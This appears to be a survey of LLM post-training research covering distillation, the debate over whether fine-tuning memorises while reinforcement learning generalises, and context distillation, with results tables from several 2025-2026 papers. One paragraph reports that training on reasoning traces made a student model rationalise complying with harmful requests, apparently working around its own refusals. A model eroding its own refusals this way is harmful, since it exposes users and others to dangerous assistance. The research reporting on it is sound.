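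In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations. For Countdown, they trained a copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, then had a fresh student imitate the copy's solutions. Another student imitated the correct solutions supplied with the puzzles, which they treated as coming from a teacher the student couldn't represent.

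The student that imitated the copy matched it on ordinary puzzles and on harder ones, whose numbers went up to 125 and targets up to 300, compared with 100 for both in training. On ordinary puzzles, on-policy distillation from the same copy was neither more accurate nor faster than imitation. The student that imitated the supplied solutions did much worse than the copy on ordinary puzzles, and the gap was larger on the harder ones.

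For GSM8K, the student was a Llama model with 3 billion weights. One teacher was a copy of the student trained by reinforcement learning, and the other was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which solves over 95% of the problems. The researchers measured forgetting with MMLU, whose exam questions mostly come from fields other than math. The student's MMLU score fell by at most 0.5 points when it imitated the copy, and by more than 2 when it imitated DeepSeek's model.

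With the right teacher, a student trained by plain imitation can therefore generalise well and forget little. The experiments are weaker evidence that realizability is the reason. A teacher that is a copy of the student also writes in the student's style, and training on familiar text does less damage in other experiments. The supplied Countdown solutions presumably also omit the trial and error that leads to an answer, and nobody showed that a model with 3 billion weights couldn't represent them.

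Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why a teacher out of the student's reach should cause trouble. Suppose the teacher solves 99.9% of problems by a shortcut the student can't carry out, and 0.1% by a slower method that it can. Demonstrations then rarely contain anything the student can use. The following ratio measures the problem, where $P_*$ is the best student that training could produce and $P_T$ is the teacher:

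$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{P_*(y \mid x)}{P_T(y \mid x)}$$

In this example, $C$ is $1/0.001$, or 1,000. If the student can represent a perfect teacher, the best student can be the teacher itself and $C$ is 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a student that sees only $N$ demonstrations falls short of the best possible score by at least about

$$\min\left\{1, \frac{C \log M}{N}\right\}$$

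where $M$ is the number of different students that training could produce. Raising $C$ from 1 to 1,000 can therefore require a thousand times as many demonstrations. The result holds even when an answer is a single step, so compounding errors can't be the cause.

On-policy distillation can avoid this problem. The student writes out the slower method itself, and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.1%, compared with practically zero for a wrong method, which is enough to tell them apart. But this works only if, among the answers the student can write, the teacher gives higher probabilities to the correct ones. If it gave a neat wrong answer a higher probability than a clumsy right one, it would train the student toward the wrong one.

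This is another reason not to choose a teacher by its score when the gap is large. Collecting more of the teacher's text can help, but it is expensive. Having the teacher score the student's attempts should help in theory, but when Qwen3-32B did this for Qwen3-8B, the student still got worse on harder problems. If the student can already solve some of the tasks, another option is to train a copy of it by reinforcement learning and use that copy as the teacher.

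A teacher that a student cannot match exactly can still be useful, because the student can be nearly as accurate without writing like it. Zhang and colleagues compared a later version of DeepSeek-R1 with a student of 8 billion weights trained on its outputs. On AIME problems, their rates of using the word "wait" differed by 29 percentage points, but their accuracy differed by only 5.5 points.

### Does fine-tuning memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

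Many researchers hold that supervised fine-tuning memorises its training data while reinforcement learning generalises. The slogan comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained a Llama model with 11 billion weights on a card version of the Game of 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this new rule. In a second task, the model followed directions through a city, which used compass points in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Both tests changed the task but stayed within the same field.

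| Test with the new rule | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game (games won) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation (correct steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

The fine-tuned model's 1.3% on the navigation task is far worse than guessing among a handful of directions. It probably kept answering with the compass points it had learned to use and ignored the new instruction. That is a real failure, but it doesn't show that the model knew nothing about navigation. The researchers also fine-tuned the model before starting reinforcement learning, so the comparison isn't between two separate methods.

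Later fine-tuning experiments used better data and more training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that, with suitable data, ordinary fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that Chu and colleagues trained without long reasoning traces. Ren, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3 base model with 14 billion weights on about 20,000 examples of different kinds. Qwen3-32B wrote both sets of traces in the table below, and the human solutions are for the same questions as the mathematics traces.

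| Test | Before | Mathematics traces | Countdown traces | Human mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8 | 95.1 | 91.5 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5 | 55.1 | 43.8 | 20.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 44.1 | 63.3 | 53.0 | 38.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2 | 68.9 | 61.3 | 52.8 |

Training on a number puzzle that contains no science raised the student's science score by nine points. Ren and colleagues think the student learned procedures such as checking a step and going back. Training on only the teacher's final solutions to the mathematics questions raised the science score to just 48.3%, so most of the gain depended on the traces.

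Stopping early would have hidden much of this, because scores in other fields often fell at first and recovered only after several passes through the data. With the same number of updates, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave a science score of 59.9%, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. The student's ability mattered too. A model with 1.7 billion weights gained little from the same traces or got worse, even in mathematics.

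Training on the traces also weakened the student's refusals of harmful requests. It gave reasons to comply, such as calling the request educational, in 67% of its responses, up from 6% before training. Training on the final solutions alone raised the figure to 31%. The persistence that helps on hard problems may have led the student to look for ways around its own refusals.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tried to compare reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on the same amount of data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 sets of other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse, especially when the solutions came from the stronger Qwen3-14B rather than from a copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning.

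But reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. Fine-tuning on as many solutions, about 138,000 including 98,000 with wrong answers, generalised about as well. Fine-tuning on a mixture of 90% solutions from the copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B did better than reinforcement learning. Larger collections of solutions contained more of the rarer methods, and students trained on them used those methods more often in other fields.

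Part of the original difference came from the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the student that had imitated Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the student must often have answered in a format the scoring program didn't accept. The untrained model scored only 9.2%, and reinforcement learning raised that to 45.7%. Some of that gain probably came from learning to use an accepted format.

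These results are evidence against the slogan as a claim about the two training methods, but they don't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary. Most of the solutions in Hou and colleagues' best mixture came from a copy of the student that had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

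## Can the gains from a prompt be trained into the weights?

A copy of the student can become a better teacher without training if its prompt contains helpful material, such as a worked solution, instructions or an error message. Context distillation trains the student to answer like that copy without having the material in its own prompt.

### From a long prompt to new weights

The name comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which used a long prompt to make a model more helpful, honest and harmless. The prompt took up space and computing time on every request, but fine-tuning on its text wouldn't have had the same effect. If a prompt consists of sample conversations about cooking and travel, they influence how the model answers a question about tax. Fine-tuning on those conversations would also make the model assign a higher probability to text about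 cooking and travel.

Context distillation copies the prompt's effect instead. Let $c$ be the helpful material and $\theta_0$ the original weights, which stay fixed. The student's weights $\theta$ start out equal to $\theta_0$, and training reduces this divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid c, x) \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

At the start, only $c$ can make the two distributions differ. If the material doesn't change how the model answers a question, the student has nothing to learn from that question.

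Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, turned this into a general procedure. The model first writes practice questions, guided by a few samples, and answers each one with the instructions and examples in its prompt. If an answer includes intermediate steps, a program can remove them and keep only the result. The student is then trained to produce the remaining answer when given only the question, or the question with a much shorter prompt.

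They tested it by having a model with 6.7 billion weights translate English questions into database queries. The table shows the percentage of queries that were correct.

| Method | Four examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Examples in the prompt | 27.7 | 28.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the examples | 13.4 | 18.9 |
| Context distillation | 22.1 | 27.9 |

With eight examples, the student kept 99% of the gain from prompting. Context distillation could train on every practice question the model wrote, while ordinary fine-tuning had only the eight examples, so some of context distillation's advantage probably comes from the extra questions. In another experiment, on ten varied tasks, the student kept about three quarters of the gain from written instructions and processed 11 times fewer tokens per question.

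### Who supplies the improvement?

A self-teacher is a copy of the student that has extra information in its context. Unlike a stronger outside teacher, it is no more capable than the student, so any gain must come from that information and the model's ability to use it.

A stronger model can still contribute by writing the context. In one experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues collected GPT-4o's solutions to chemistry questions. A Qwen model that was given these solutions in its prompt served as the teacher for a copy of itself that saw only the questions. The teacher's prompt asked for "a response of your own", so the teacher could use the content of GPT-4o's solutions without adopting their wording.

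*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a similar approach for a weaker model that grades other models' answers. The weaker grader read an expert grader's feedback and wrote its own assessments. The researchers discarded any that mentioned the feedback, then fine-tuned the grader on the rest. This recovered about 80% of the performance gap, as much as training on the same number of the expert's full assessments did.

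A student model can also benefit from both a larger teacher and the information in that teacher's prompt. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* that smaller students can learn from larger teachers whose prompts contain lessons from earlier attempts.

The self-teacher has to use the information in its context, and small models often do this poorly. On the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues' method scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning when the student had 3 billion weights, but four points higher when it had 7 billion and seven points higher when it had 14 billion.

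Ordinary fine-tuning on medical answers without reasoning made a reasoning model worse, as described earlier. Training with the self-teacher instead raised the same model's accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%, and its responses stayed nearly as long as before. The self-teacher still reasoned at length after seeing a short answer, so the student didn't learn to stop reasoning.

Self-distillation can also teach new facts. Shenfeld and colleagues used articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the student had not seen in pretraining. After ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers about the articles, the student got every detail right on 80% of direct questions. After self-distillation it scored 89%, close to the 91% it reached with the right article in its prompt. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 80% after ordinary fine-tuning,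 98% after self-distillation and 100% with the article in its prompt. The self-teacher needed both the article and a worked answer in its prompt. When it had only the article, the student scored just 75% on direct questions after training.

Self-distillation used about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took four times as long, because the student wrote new answers throughout training. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids this extra computation by using the self-teacher's probabilities on the original demonstration. The self-distilled student also sometimes began its answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Ignoring the first few tokens during training mostly fixed this. Shenfeld and colleagues also found it difficult to turn an ordinary assistant into a reasoning model this way.

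### Learning from an error message

The extra information can come from the student's own failures. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), the student attempts a programming problem and a program tests the code. The self-teacher's prompt includes the error message and any correct solution from the student's other tries. The self-teacher then scores each token of the student's attempt, as in other on-policy distillation.

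For example, a user asks for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the student's code includes $n$ itself. The feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in its prompt, the self-teacher gives a much lower probability to the code that sets the upper limit, while the probabilities of most other tokens hardly change.

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 problems from LiveCodeBench and tested for forgetting on three other benchmarks. ArenaHard, which has two parts, uses a model to judge answers to real users' requests.

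| Training | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard requests | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the self-teacher's correct answers | 42.7 | 83.7 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 61.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.2 | 82.2 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 62.3 |
| Self-distillation | 48.8 | 83.2 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 62.9 |

Self-distillation gave the largest gain in programming and the smallest average loss on other tests, at 1.1 points, mostly from ArenaHard. It therefore reduced forgetting but didn't prevent it. The programming gain is less general than it looks, because the student practised on the same 131 problems used in the test, and the researchers held back only some of the checks on its code. On science and tool-use questions that were new to the students, self-distillation averaged about 70%, compared with 67% for reinforcement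 learning, and its answers were less than a third as long.

Fine-tuning on the self-teacher's answers brought the student to 42.7%, almost the same as the self-teacher's score before training (42.5%). The student that wrote its own attempts scored much higher. Improvement in its teacher's weights during training was not the main reason, since freezing them hardly lowered the student's score. But the teacher's prompt kept changing as the student made new mistakes and found new solutions.

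This method also depends on how well the model uses its context. It barely beat reinforcement learning with the smallest Qwen3 model and did worse with a 1.5-billion-weight model from the previous generation.

### Learning from a record of attempts

An agent's record of trial and error can be too long to keep in every prompt. Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, had agents repeatedly attempt 749 software tasks and six text-adventure games, with earlier attempts in the prompt. A typical record held more than 80,000 tokens.

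To train the student, the researchers go back through a record one step at a time, a method they call experience distillation. At each step, the self-teacher has information from the whole record, including what happened later, and decides what the agent should do next. The student learns to make the same decision from only the steps up to that point. Nobody has to run the task again, because the new decisions aren't carried out and each one starts from the original record.

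| Method | Software tasks solved (%) | Average game score |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 5.3 | 18.5 |
| Record in the prompt | 76.4 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the record | 8.0 | 17.8 |
| Experience distillation | 51.4 | 43.8 |

The student kept 65% of the prompt's gain on the software tasks and 93% on the games. Fine-tuning on the record probably failed because it taught the student to repeat the wrong turns along with the right ones, whereas the self-teacher could see how each turn ended.

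These scores are for tasks the agents had already attempted. On 494 new software tasks, experience distillation raised the success rate only from 4.6% to 8.8%. The gain was about the same for code repositories the student had never seen, so the student did learn something general. But most of the 46-point gain on the original tasks seems to come from knowledge of those tasks, which is of little use once someone has fixed the bugs in them.

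The method needs fewer attempts than reinforcement learning but more generated text. Reinforcement learning reached only 17.7% on the original software tasks, even with 9.6 times as many attempts. But the self-teacher had to write about 172 million tokens of training data, nearly three times the length of the records. With about 10 million tokens, the student kept 32% of the prompt's gain instead of 65%. The method makes sense if an attempt requires an expensive experiment or a person's time.

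The July results conflict with the two January papers on who should write the training text. Both Shenfeld and colleagues and Hübotter and colleagues got better results when the student wrote it. On two of the games, Gou and colleagues found that the student kept 97% and 98% of the prompt's gain when it trained on the self-teacher's decisions, but only 9% and 0.4% when it trained on its own. They suspect that a student without the record rarely tries the moves it would make with the record, so the self-teacher can rarely reward them. In the January experiments, by contrast, students could already solve many of the problems. However, Gou and colleagues also switched from the forward to the reverse divergence, which teaches a student little about tokens it considers very unlikely. Their comparison doesn't show which change made the student keep less of the gain.

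### When does new learning overwrite old skills?

Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, propose a mathematical explanation for why a self-teacher might cause less forgetting. They treat reasoning as a walk through a network of statements. Most steps are routine, like rearranging an equation, but a few are essential, like deciding to use a particular theorem. They assume that the model learned the routine steps in pretraining but rarely takes the essential ones.

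The self-teacher gets a hint that lists only the essential steps of a correct solution. Its probabilities differ from the student's only where those steps begin, so training changes nothing elsewhere. Ordinary fine-tuning on the full solution also trains the routine steps. If an old task and a new one require different routine steps from the same statement, fine-tuning on the new solution replaces the old steps with the new ones.

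Suppose an old task has ten correct solutions, all equally likely, and a new task conflicts with a fraction $q$ of them. If the tasks' inputs overlap, long training on full solutions to the new task eventually limits success on the old one to

$$S_{\text{after}} \leq (1-q)\, S_{\text{before}}$$

If four of the ten solutions conflict, a success rate of 90% falls to at most 54%. If none conflict, ordinary fine-tuning need not cause forgetting in this model. Uemura and Suzuki prove that, with the hints, later tasks never lower the probability of the essential steps the student has learned.

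That guarantee relies on the assumption that related tasks never need different essential steps from the same point. A student that replaces an old method with a new one may well violate that assumption. A full demonstration or error message can also change the self-teacher's probabilities in many more places than a short hint would, which may be why Hübotter and colleagues still saw some forgetting.

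Changing so little also has disadvantages. The student keeps the original model's bad routine habits, which fine-tuning on full solutions could correct. It also learns nothing about steps it never reaches. In the model, a student can score well from the usual starting point and still fail when started halfway along a rarely used route.

Uemura and Suzuki also trained Qwen3-1.7B on algebra and then on probability. The self-distilled student kept its algebra skills, while the fine-tuned one lost much of them. This result supports the theory only weakly, because they designed the hints to act at single points and capped how far a hint could move the self-teacher's probabilities.

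### Fine-tuning with examples in the prompt

Another way to combine fine-tuning and prompting is to fine-tune the student on prompts that contain examples, then keep including examples in its prompts afterwards. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, compared this with fine-tuning alone and prompting alone on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The students were Gemma 2 models, and the examples came with the tasks rather than from a teacher. The table shows average accuracy on new questions.

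| Examples available | Student (billions of weights) | Fine-tuning | Prompting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 27.3 | 37.2 | 55.3 |
| 30 | 9 | 52.8 | 57.1 | 68.7 |
| 30 | 27 | 62.6 | 64.6 | 72.3 |
| About 150 | 2 | 50.7 | 37.6 | 67.5 |
| About 150 | 9 | 69.7 | 56.6 | 78.7 |
| About 150 | 27 | 72.6 | 64.2 | 81.8 |

Prompting did better than fine-tuning when there were 30 examples and worse when there were 150, but combining the two always beat using either alone. With 150 examples, the 9-billion-weight student also beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much stronger model that scored 76.6% with prompting alone. The smallest student gained the most from the combination.

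The combination did not help with translation from Kurdish and Bemba into English, where both kinds of fine-tuning did slightly worse than prompting. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that the model already translated into English well and that fine-tuning on a few hundred examples harmed this ability more than it helped.

Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contrast Matters* that training a model on prompts with randomly chosen examples can teach it to ignore its prompt. They fine-tuned four models with one to eight billion weights on translation, database queries and turning requests into commands. Students trained with random examples did about equally well whether or not the prompt contained an example that closely matched the question. When it did, they did worse than students fine-tuned without examples. Random examples rarely help with the question, so training does little to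 teach the student to use them.

Choosing the most similar examples for each training prompt caused the opposite problem. These students used close matches well but were usually weaker without one. They had learned less of the task itself and were somewhat more likely to copy answers from the prompt. The researchers measured copying with an artificial test, in which they shuffled the answers in the prompt so that each was paired with the wrong question, then checked whether the student repeated one anyway.

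Mixing the two kinds of prompt largely solved both problems. Some prompts contained random examples, some similar ones, and some one similar example among random ones. The researchers also added a few paraphrases of the question with its correct answer. The student then had to distinguish relevant examples from irrelevant ones, and it did well at every level of similarity.

Random examples may have worked for Bornschein and colleagues because many BIG-Bench Hard tasks repeat the same kind of puzzle, so any example resembles the question. In translation, an example sentence may have nothing in common with the one being translated.

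### Cost, flexibility and forgetting

Like other fine-tuning, context distillation reduces the compute needed to run the student, because the material is no longer in the prompt. But the owner can't change the student's behaviour by editing a file. Snell and colleagues showed that a second round of context distillation can replace instructions from the first, though this requires training the student again.

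A student trained with examples in its prompt is easier to update. If a translator corrects a sentence, the owner can add the correction to the collection, and the student can use it on the next similar sentence. This works only if training has taught the student to use closely matching examples. The examples make each prompt longer, so every question takes slightly more computation. In Bornschein and colleagues' tests, a single example provided most of the benefit, and more than about five added nothing. The 9-billion-weight student trained this way beat a 27-billion-weight model that was only prompted by 14 points, so using a smaller model could easily save more computation than the longer prompt adds.

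Combining prompting with fine-tuning can cause forgetting, unlike prompting alone, because it changes the weights and removing the examples doesn't change them back. Neither Bornschein and colleagues nor Malu and colleagues tested whether their students got worse at unrelated tasks, so an owner should check for this, as after any fine-tuning. LoRA is easier to undo than changing all the weights, and it gave Bornschein and colleagues' 9-billion-weight student nearly the same accuracy (78.9% compared with 78.7%).
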